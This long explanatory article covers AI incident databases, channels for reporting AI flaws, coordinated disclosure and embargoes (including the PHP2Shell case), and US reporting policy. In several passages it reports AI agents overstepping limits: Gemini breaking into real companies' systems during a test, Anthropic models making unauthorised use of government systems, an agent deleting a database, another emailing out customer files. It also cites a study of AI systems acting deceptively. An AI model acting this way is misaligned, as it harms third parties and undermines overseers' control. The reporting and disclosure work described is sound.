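Sean McGregor runs the non-profit behind the AI Incident Database. His slides for NIST's May workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), describe how the project chose its name. It rejected "vulnerabilities, threats, hazards" as "not event-y", and "accidents" because that word excludes intentional harm.

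The AI Incident Database gives one number to each incident and another to each report about it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one. Several articles about one event can share an incident number, so a journalist who finds one article can see the others. By September 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1,697 and the report numbers 7,977.

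Incident numbers don't follow the order of events. In September the database's front page listed incident 1690, about a Kansas police officer who used a licence-plate camera system to track his estranged wife. The date beside the report was 16 September 2026, but the web address of the original news story contains the date 31 October 2022. Sorting by the front page's date would put the case almost four years too late.

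### Uncertain dates, causes and extent

Some incidents have no clear date. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not tell when the faulty parts of the system came into use. The end date was also unclear, because some families lost custody of their children and the harm continued long after the accusations. The editors also had difficulty deciding whether this was one incident or one for each family.

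Repeated failures raise a similar problem. The editors proposed the term *variant* for an incident that has the same causes as a known one, involves the same system and does similar harm. This lets them link thousands of similar chatbot errors without writing a full entry for each. But they need to know the cause, which news reports often don't explain. Several entries about crashes of the same car model may lack the technical detail to show whether the same fault caused them.

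To establish that an AI system caused a harm, an investigator also has to judge what would have happened without it. Even the full records might not show whether the Dutch authorities would have accused the same families if officials had chosen the cases by hand. Paeth and colleagues therefore recommend methods that allow for uncertainty. One classification system used with the database marks each detail of a failure as "known" or "potential" and keeps the supporting passage from the report.

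The extent of harm is just as hard to read from a list of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described large groups of users rather than one person.

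### The OECD monitor and duplicate reports

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports into clusters. It covers far more than human editors could, but a cluster is a weaker basis for an identifier than an editor's decision, because stories about different events can use similar words. Both collections also over-represent dramatic events and those reported in English.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and a third collection, AIAAIC. It used language models to screen the OECD's clusters for real harm and to label the incidents, and it merged records that described the same event. The result was 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. The merging was necessary because the three collections number their incidents separately and have no shared identifier.

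The researchers compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, using the date the harm began where they could find it. For 865 of the incidents, almost half, they had to use the date a database listed for the event. Their main results held with either kind of date, but anyone measuring how fast companies respond to incidents would need to separate the two.

Social media posts are harder still to merge. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected 895 posts about AI systems that appeared to act deceptively or against their users' wishes, and removed duplicates in three steps:

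1. Software grouped posts with similar meanings.
2. It merged groups that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, if their wording was similar enough.
3. The researchers checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand.

This method might merge reports from two companies that lost databases to the same agent in the same week, or fail to match two very different descriptions of one loss. A report should therefore include details that distinguish the event, such as the exact time and the name of the affected service, even when the product and the failure are well known.

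### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that many other programs used. If a program cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the library could send the answer to a different user. OpenAI later said the fault might also have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

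The bug in redis-py is CVE-2023-28858. The first fix was incomplete, so the remaining problem has its own number, CVE-2023-28859. An online shop that uses redis-py needs both numbers to work out which version is safe, even if the shop has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

A ChatGPT subscriber needs to know when the leak happened, what strangers could have seen and whether OpenAI has contacted everyone affected. The two CVE numbers don't help much with that. An incident number can connect OpenAI's account with users' screenshots, press reports and both CVE records. It can also connect them with later events that would be out of place in a CVE record for redis-py. For example, less than two weeks after the leak, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and cited the leak among its reasons.

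## Choosing where to send a report

An incident number is useful only once a report reaches someone who can act on it. The user who posted a screenshot of an agent emailing customer files to strangers may have reached thousands of people, but not the employee who could switch the agent off. The user could instead have written to the business running the agent, the model's developer, a regulator or a newspaper.

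A finder should usually start with whoever can stop the harm soonest. In the customer files case, that is the business running the agent, because it can cut off the agent's email access in minutes. The developer would first have to work out which of its customers was affected. With the medical chatbot's dosage error, only the developer can repair the model, but a hospital can tell its nurses today to check every dose.

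### Eight channels compared

The table describes how each channel usually works, though organisations differ. A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the handling of such reports.

| Channel | Who reads it, and when | Reply to the sender | Checking who sent it | Sender's legal protection | Who else learns of it |
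| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's security inbox or bug bounty | Security staff, on most working days | Usually, with a case number | Platform account or signed email | Often a promise not to sue, if the sender follows the rules | Usually nobody at first |
| Developer's feedback form | Product or safety staff, often in bulk | Automatic or none | User's account | Ordinary terms of service | Usually nobody |
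| Coordinator such as CERT/CC | Analysts, on working days | Usually, with a case number | Account, unless the sender is anonymous | No immunity, but it may withhold the sender's name | Affected companies, then the public |
| Regulator's portal | Officials, on working days | Usually a reference number | Official account or follow-up call | Whistleblower law may cover employees | Other agencies, and sometimes courts |
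| Affected third party | Whoever watches the inbox, perhaps rarely | Unpredictable | Difficult if it has never heard of the sender | Nothing specific | Its regulator, insurer or the police |
| Incident database | Editors, as time allows | Often only when the entry appears | Editors mostly check the published source | Nothing specific | Everyone |
| Journalist | One reporter, the same day if interested | Only if interested | Reporter checks, and can keep the name secret | Depends on the country's source protection | The company, then everyone |
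| Public post | Anyone, at once | None guaranteed | Social media account | Weakest, especially if the claim is wrong | Everyone, including attackers |

Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which Longpre and colleagues found confusing even for experienced researchers. For example, Google sorts prompt-based attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its bug bounty. Reports about harmful content go elsewhere. A finder who can't tell where a flaw belongs should probably write to the security team and ask them to forward the report, since that inbox is the most likely to have a person reading it.

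Many organisations list the address for reports in a file called security.txt, kept at a standard place on their websites. Under RFC 9116, an internet standard from 2022, the file must include a contact and an expiry date. It can also include an encryption key.

An automatic reply shows only that a server received the message. The sender should ask for a case number and a named contact, and decide in advance how long to wait before trying another route. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat unread in a public inbox for a day and a half, and a phone call could have shortened the delay.

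### Messages from strangers

"Our AI agent broke into your server" looks a lot like the start of a scam. An organisation that has never dealt with the sender has good reason to be suspicious, particularly if the email contains a link or an attachment. A company that has to send such a notice can make it easier to check:

1. Send it from the company's own domain, so that the recipient can verify the DKIM signature.
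2. Include a detail that an outsider would be unlikely to know, such as the name of an internal file and the UTC time at which the agent opened it.
3. Leave out passwords and personal data until the recipient has confirmed a secure way to receive them.
4. Ask the recipient to call back on a number from the company's public website, not one in the email.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous reporting by who can learn the reporter's identity. Confidential reporting often suits both the reporter and the receiver, because the receiver can check who the reporter is and ask questions without telling anyone else the name.

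Anonymity makes follow-up harder but not impossible. A sender can sign each message with the same private key, which shows that all the messages came from the same person without revealing who it is. The EU's AI Office runs an online tool through which insiders can report anonymously and still get replies.

### Legal risks for the sender

Testing a model can break its developer's terms of service even if the tester means well. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel cite terms that ban "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection". They want developers to offer a *safe harbour*, a commitment not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules of engagement. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), the proposal would also protect researchers from account bans, which could end their work without a lawsuit.

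A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It is also less clear how the policy applies to someone testing a chatbot for dangerous medical advice. Employees have different protections. For example, California's SB 53 protects some staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

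Evidence can also create legal problems. A finder who downloads leaked customer files to prove the leak may breach privacy law. Possessing or submitting sexual images of children, real or synthetic, may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this in only one of the 12 systems they compared, the AI Incident Database, although Google directs people to a separate route for illegal content.

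### What finders do without a clear channel

In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders report flaws in AI systems. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel write that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one developer, even though other companies' models may have the same flaw. Longpre told Stanford HAI that people who find flaws tend either to email the developer quietly and never hear what happened, or to shame it on social media. Neither approach guarantees that the developer will fix the flaw. These are informed impressions, not counts, so they don't establish how often each happens.

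The paper's standard report form has fields for the system, the relevant times, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. The finder adds tags to help the receiver set priorities. For bad outputs, the paper also recommends including statistics on how often they occur.

A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to all the developers, hosting services and agencies that need them. Many companies offer only an email address, which is poorly suited to anonymous reports or to long exchanges while engineers reproduce a flaw.

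### How existing forms differ

FLARE-AI is partly a response to these problems. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared four forms from three AI developers, three from security organisations, and five from incident databases and similar projects. They recorded what each one accepted, whose products it covered, how much information it collected, and what happened to a report afterwards. Seven of the 12 are below.

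| Form | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Coordinates with others | Allows public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 8 to 9 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | 4 | Yes | Yes |
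| OpenAI's content report | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | 6 to 9 | No | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | No | 18 to 20 | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | Yes | 7 | No | Yes |

Of the 12, three allowed anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations and nine allowed public disclosure. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a "yes" under coordination doesn't necessarily mean that a report will reach other developers.

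Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about whether the finder had gone public or was about to. Without that information, a developer might schedule a repair for next month while strangers are already copying the attack from a social media post. A finder who writes to several places at once, such as a developer, a coordinator and a reporter, should list all of them in each message. Otherwise, the recipients may mistake the messages for independent reports and waste work.

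FLARE-AI's own form starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve sexual images of children?

The first two answers determine which questions come next, so a person reporting the dosage error doesn't have to describe an attacker. Answering yes to the third question stops the submission and shows guidance on which authorities to contact. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. At the end, the finder can download the report without sending it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases and have the software send it to them.

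This approach spares finders a lot of typing while leaving them in control. But the software doesn't format reports for particular regulators, and the researchers have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early prototypes on real flaws they had found before. These trials helped the designers remove confusing questions, but they can't show what an annoyed user with no security training would do.

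### When a newspaper sets the date

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a hacking test. Irregular, an outside testing company, was running the exercise against a fictional business that happened to have the same name as a real one. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model should not have had internet access but did. Google says the model stopped each time it realised it had entered a real company's system.

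Irregular notified the AI developers affected by its testing problems in late July. Google told the public about the break-ins on 18 September, and Fischer and Presta write that it did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. This was seven to eight and a half weeks after Irregular's notice and 110 to 140 days after the break-ins.

A request for comment gives a company a deadline, because the company knows the story will probably run with or without its side. Google seems to have had no other deadline. Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents in tests run by Irregular, so anyone counting the affected developers that summer would have missed Google.

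The newspaper probably didn't prevent any further harm, though. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying it had fixed all known problems on its side weeks earlier. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, but its quoted statement gives no date. For those companies, the date of Google's private notice matters far more than 18 September. The press can force disclosure only when a reporter hears about a case, so it is a poor substitute for a channel that works every time.

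### What investors learn

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often publicly listed companies tell their investors about serious AI failures, which a finder might assume they eventually have to do. They matched 307 of 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special filings over the next 12 months.

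| Most specific thing in the filings | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A direct legal consequence, without identifying the incident | 3 |
| General language about a similar technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few specific disclosures mostly concerned incidents with large costs or formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving unit, Cruise. Severity alone made no detectable difference, but with only seven disclosures the study could easily have missed an effect.

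This isn't evidence that the other companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's harmful advice to one family may be financially trivial for Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents, but the result is similar without them. The sample leaves out private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic when most of these incidents happened, and anything the press never covered.

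Allmendinger and colleagues used a looser test, checking whether a company's filings disclosed the same type of risk rather than the incident itself. Even when they grouped risks into seven broad areas, 42% of incidents had no match in the company's filings. Someone who wants an AI incident on the public record should submit it to a database, because the company's filings are unlikely to identify it.

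### Telling the US government

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Anthropic had just told officials about its models' visa applications and other unauthorised use of government systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement, which describes the duty as "not optional", in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. They noted that it was unclear how officials would enforce the duty or what the penalties would be.

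The following week the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. A day later NIST, NSA and CISA issued their voluntary practices. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also tell developers to set up channels to receive reports of control incidents from outsiders.

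Much remains unsettled, as Wei and Heim's framework helps show. They reviewed incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices that the designers of any reporting system must make.

| Choice | Options | US officials' position so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | Both |
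| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | AI companies report to federal officials |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Any incident involving a company's models |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Incidents, with near misses in the voluntary guidance |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law | "Not optional", but with no stated penalty |
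| Reporter's anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open in Anthropic's case, since officials named it |
| What follows | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Repairs and public disclosure by the company |

Choosing between learning and accountability as the goal of a reporting system may cause the most trouble. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both, because people who expect a fine are less willing to describe their mistakes. They suggest a separate system for each. US officials want early, candid reports, but they have also warned that they will not tolerate delay, and in a December memo the Attorney General told prosecutors to examine companies' records of what their AI systems did.

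The task force seems to have noticed the conflict. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This would reduce the companies' legal risk from regulators, but customers could presumably still sue.

The task force has also considered taking reports from organisations other than developers. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) says that in November the task force discussed getting critical sectors to report attacks carried out with AI. This is sensible because Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion and OpenAI did not. Wei and Heim give a comparable example from aviation, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports of aircraft hitting wildlife and added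 detail to another 7%. But the US law that supports sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December.

Victims still have little advice to follow. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October guidance leaves them exposed. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, so a company that finds somebody else's agent on its server will learn what the developer should do, but little about what to do itself.

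Companies also can't be sure who in government will read a report. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which helped write the guidance, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that sends the centre technical details should assume that political officials may see them.

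The process was still incomplete in early December. In November, NIST had listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities as future work. At the end of that month, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. On 3 December, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) names only one of these deadlines, the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors.

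### Posting in public or reporting in private

A public post can reach people the finder cannot identify. Hugging Face's July announcement reached OpenAI within a day or so, before either company knew whose agents were responsible.

Publicity also makes a company more likely to respond. After Jason Lemkin posted about the Replit agent that had deleted his database, Replit's chief executive apologised publicly within days and promised changes. But Lemkin was a well-known investor with a large following, and an ordinary customer might have got no answer. Other users can also test a public claim and add what they have seen, whereas a private report leaves the company as the only judge of its own failure.

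The case for private reporting is strongest when publication would help an attacker. Anyone can copy a working jailbreak from a post, and the developer may need days to block it. Private reporting also limits the damage from fakes like the Golden Gate Bridge screenshot, because the developer can check its records before anyone publishes the claim. Public posts can also expose people who appear in a conversation or log and never agreed to its publication.

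Where to send a report depends largely on whether readers can protect themselves. Nurses who hear about the dosage error can check their patients' doses, and an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing about it, so an early public warning makes sense once the finder has repeated the test. Few readers can defend themselves against a new jailbreak, so the finder should tell the developer privately first.

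It is often possible to separate the warning from the evidence. The finder in the customer files case could have posted this, with an invented product name:

> The Mailhand support agent sent customer files to outside addresses at 09:10 UTC today. If you run it, turn off its email access now. I have sent the logs to the company that runs it and to the model's developer.

Other businesses would know what to switch off, and the files would stay private. The finder could also add the log's hash to the post. If the company and the developer don't reply, contacting a coordinator is a better next step than posting the full log, because its analysts have contacts at both and can find out who else runs the same agent.

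## Who is told first: coordinated disclosure and embargoes

Someone who finds a new jailbreak and reports it privately to the model's developer still has to decide how long to keep quiet about it. The usual practice in software security is *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed schedule. An *embargo* is the agreement to keep the report private until a set date or event.

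### From private report to joint publication

Deskhand, the invented program whose login page accepts old passwords, can illustrate the usual steps:

1. On 4 March the researcher reports the flaw to the vendor in private, with instructions for reproducing it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, ideally within a day or two.
3. By 9 March its engineers have reproduced the flaw, and they assign a CVE number.
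4. They write a fix and test it.
5. The vendor and the researcher agree to publish on 20 April.
6. On that day the vendor releases the fix with an advisory, and the researcher publishes a separate account.

The acknowledgement can be short. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers who work with the programming language PHP to reply quickly, even if they have nothing to say yet, and to promise only what they can deliver. It also warns that GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo date, so the maintainer and the reporter have to record it elsewhere.

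Validating a report takes more work. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team gives no verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026).

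A time limit stops the vendor from putting off the fix forever. CERT/CC has long used 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days under its 2025 policy, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Deskhand's vendor took 47 days. These limits are voluntary customs, and a finder can give more time to a vendor that is making progress.

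If a vendor doesn't answer and a coordinator can't reach it either, the finder usually publishes when the deadline passes, preferably with a way for users to protect themselves. The prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to answer.

### When a delay protects people

Publishing a flaw informs attackers and defenders at the same time, and attackers can often act sooner. Searchlight Cyber, a security company that found a flaw in the website software WordPress, says attackers were exploiting it less than two days after the patch came out. If the details had come out before the patch, users would have had no fix to install. An embargo is meant to have the fix ready by the time attackers learn of the flaw. It works only if few people know about the flaw, somebody can fix it, and it isn't already hurting anyone.

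Secrecy fails when somebody leaks the flaw or finds it independently. Companies can also weaken it for commercial reasons. Searchlight Cyber advertises that its customers could see the WordPress flaw more than two days before the public advisory. Early access helped those customers, but any of them could have leaked the flaw, and everyone else had to wait.

A fix may be impossible, late or incomplete. For example, the first fix for the redis-py bug behind the 2023 ChatGPT leak solved only part of the problem. Some products are so old that nobody will write a fix, and when there is one, users still have to install it.

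The flaw may already be hurting people without the vendor's knowledge. In the Deskhand example, an intruder first logged in with an old password on 3 February, a month before the researcher found the flaw. Something similar seems to have happened in 2026 with cPanel, a program for managing web servers. webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) dates the first attacks to 23 February and the public advisory to 28 April. An industry source told the site that cPanel had received a private report about two weeks before the advisory and had at first replied that nothing was wrong. If so, attackers knew about the flaw during those two weeks while secrecy kept it from server owners, who could have restricted access. A vendor should therefore search for signs of attack before it agrees to an embargo, and keep searching until the embargo ends.

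### Many vendors and one date

Coordination gets harder when several vendors have to fix the same flaw. Allen Householder of CERT/CC set out a way to manage this in *Designing Vultron* (2022). In the Vultron model, each participant keeps track of its own progress with the report, the status of the embargo, and the status of the flaw. The last of these comes down to six yes-or-no questions:

- Does the vendor know about the flaw?
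- Does it have a fix ready?
- Have users installed the fix?
- Does the public know about the flaw?
- Is working attack code public?
- Has anyone observed attacks?

The first three events must happen in order, which allows four combinations. Each of the other three may or may not have happened, which allows eight. For a single vendor, the flaw can therefore be in 4 × 8 = 32 states. With several vendors, the first three events can differ between them, so one may have a fix ready while another doesn't yet know about the flaw. The last three are the same for everyone.

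Participants use those shared answers to decide whether to start or end an embargo. They should not start one if the public already knows about the flaw, attack code is public or attacks have begun, and they should end an existing one early if any of these happens. When participants propose different lengths, under Vultron they start with the shortest and then negotiate an extension, so that an embargo is in force during the negotiation.

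Each additional participant makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the probability that the secret is kept falls from about 97% (0.99³) with three participants to about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) with a hundred. But a vendor that is left out will learn of the flaw on publication day, with no fix for its customers.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, close to 100 vendors were keeping secret two critical flaws in PHP, soon known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server. About 70% of websites use PHP, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*.

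The chronology below draws mainly on the PHP Foundation's account and on *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). The entries about Chainguard, which supplies ready-made builds of open-source software, draw partly on its chief executive Dan Lorenc's account in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

| Date (UTC where the hour appears) | Who learned or did what |
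| --- | --- |
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw, but nobody finds a way to exploit it |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying problem, and Calif shows that it lets an attacker run code |
| 24 August | Wiz, another security firm, reports further ways to attack |
| 25 September | PHP's developers open a draft fix |
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
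| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin circulating online |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes builds that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the fix |

The fix was already late when the embargo began. PHP's security team had considered several remedies since 2024, but each risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and the team, which worked by consensus, could not settle on one. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Once the August reports showed what an attacker could do, the Foundation's security staff made the fix their top priority.

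The secret was then kept for 70 days before it came out in several places at once. Daubois describes an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News, screenshots that remained after the post was gone, and a public confirmation by the security firm watchTowr, which gave both CVE numbers. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif also accidentally published a video of a working attack.

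Greig dates the first rumours to two days before 21 October, or the 19th. The Foundation says disclosure went well until two days before the *targeted* release date of Thursday 22 October, which points to the 20th. Lorenc remembers news leaking on both days.

PHP moved the release forward by about a day. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes the public notice in which the team reserved the right to publish even sooner if details came out or attacks began. But distributors were still packaging the fix, and the release came about 23 hours after the CVE numbers appeared. For most of that time, site owners knew they were at risk but had no fix to install.

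They also had bad advice. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about many details, including a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2 and a version of PHP that never shipped. The most widely shared precaution was to turn off a setting that mattered for only one of the two flaws, so a site owner who did only this was still exposed to the other.

### The dispute over ending the embargo early

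Chainguard released its fixed builds six hours and 19 minutes before everyone else. Lorenc says that several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed attacks by then, and that he told the group of his decision immediately. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that the vendors had seen only probing and attempts to exploit the flaws, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team.

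Amazon's records don't settle whether any attack succeeded before the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before them. Arghire (2026) gives the date as 17 October and also refers to attempts, although the headline, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, suggests that the attacks worked. The PHP Foundation had found no working exploit by the time of the release.

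Barnes argues that if probing alone ended an embargo, no embargo would last, because somebody is always probing. Routine scans are constant, but attempts aimed at a secret flaw are more worrying because they suggest that an outsider knows about it. An embargo agreement should specify whether failed attempts end the embargo and who decides.

Lorenc had a reasonable case for publishing sooner, since the leak had already made the embargo much less useful. But by acting alone, Chainguard gave attackers a copy of the fix to study while most PHP users still couldn't install it. An earlier joint release would have been better if the distributors could have been ready.

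### Whether the PHP embargo worked

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to Greig. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote at the start of the second week that the public attack code did not appear to work and that the flaws were very hard to exploit.

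Whittaker concludes that the embargo largely held and gave the biggest web hosts time to patch, though he also credits luck. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process broke down "at the moment of truth". Both descriptions fit, because the embargo protected people for ten weeks and failed in the last two days. The shutdowns, the early patching or the difficulty of the attack could explain the lack of mass attacks, so their absence doesn't show that the shutdowns were unnecessary. Few site owners could have known on 21 October how difficult the attack was.

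Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the fix, since PHP no longer updates its older versions. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another PHP flaw became public two days after the fix was released, and that users were still waiting for a patch for it on the morning of 19 November. Later that day, PHP fixed seven critical flaws, one of which involved an incomplete PHP2Shell fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

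### Why AI shortens the safe length of an embargo

The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely it is that somebody else will find the flaw. If other people find it at random and at a steady rate, the risk is easy to estimate:

```
chance that nobody else finds it in t days = e^(−t/T)

T = average number of days until somebody else finds it

T = 365, t = 90:   e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78
T = 30,  t = 90:   e^(−3)    ≈ 0.05
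```

If somebody else would take a year on average to find the flaw, a 90-day embargo has a 78% chance of ending first. If AI tools cut the average to a month, the chance falls to 5%. Keeping the risk of rediscovery below 10% would limit the embargo to 38 days in the first case and three in the second.

The PHP flaws had existed for more than a decade, yet Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. This makes rediscovery look faster than it was, because the two were examining the same code at the same time, Calif as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its security models.

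Chainguard's experience is more worrying. The company had just heard that something was coming in PHP, and Lorenc says it found the flaw in one night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. An attacker with a similar model might find such a flaw from the same kind of hint.

AI models change what people can safely say during an embargo. Under its 2025 policy, Project Zero announces the affected product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. This announcement used to reveal very little, but an attacker could now use it to choose which code to give to an AI model.

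Shortening embargoes is only a partial answer because some fixes take months. The fix for the main PHP flaw touched 390 files, and its final version dates from 18 October, more than two months after the reports. The Foundation says AI helps its security team check and group reports, but people still work on every patch. If AI speeds up discovery more than repair, vendors will more often have to choose between publishing without a fix and keeping a flaw secret when attackers may already know about it. They can reduce the damage by preparing a temporary precaution early, which users can take if the flaw leaks.

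### Jailbreaks that work on several models

After a developer blocks one wording of a jailbreak, a slightly different wording may still work, and the same method may also work on competitors' models. This makes it unclear when to end an embargo and whom to tell.

The idea of adapting coordinated disclosure to AI models goes back at least to Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They point out that everyone expects models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, while a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intent and scope, which makes it important to know what the developer intended. Their proposal has four parts:

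- The developer publishes a fuller *model card*, a document that states what the model is for and where its limits are.
- The stated scope expands to include common uses that the developer did not foresee.
- An independent panel settles disputes.
- Software helps to check and reproduce reports.

Without the expanding scope, the developer of the medical chatbot could dismiss the Portuguese dosage error by saying the product was never meant for Portuguese, even if thousands of nurses used it in Portuguese.

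A trial along these lines took place in August 2024 at the hacker conference DEF CON, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the panel judging the submissions came from OLMo's own safety programme, so the trial did not test independent judgement.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse for jailbreaks, an independent organisation that would take in reports, grade them and pass them on.

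| Question | Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Jailbreak clearinghouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does it cover? | Any behaviour outside a model's intent and scope, including bias | Jailbreaks |
| Who judges a report? | An independent panel, if there is a dispute | The clearinghouse, on a standard scale |
| Who hears first? | The model's developer | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at the same time |
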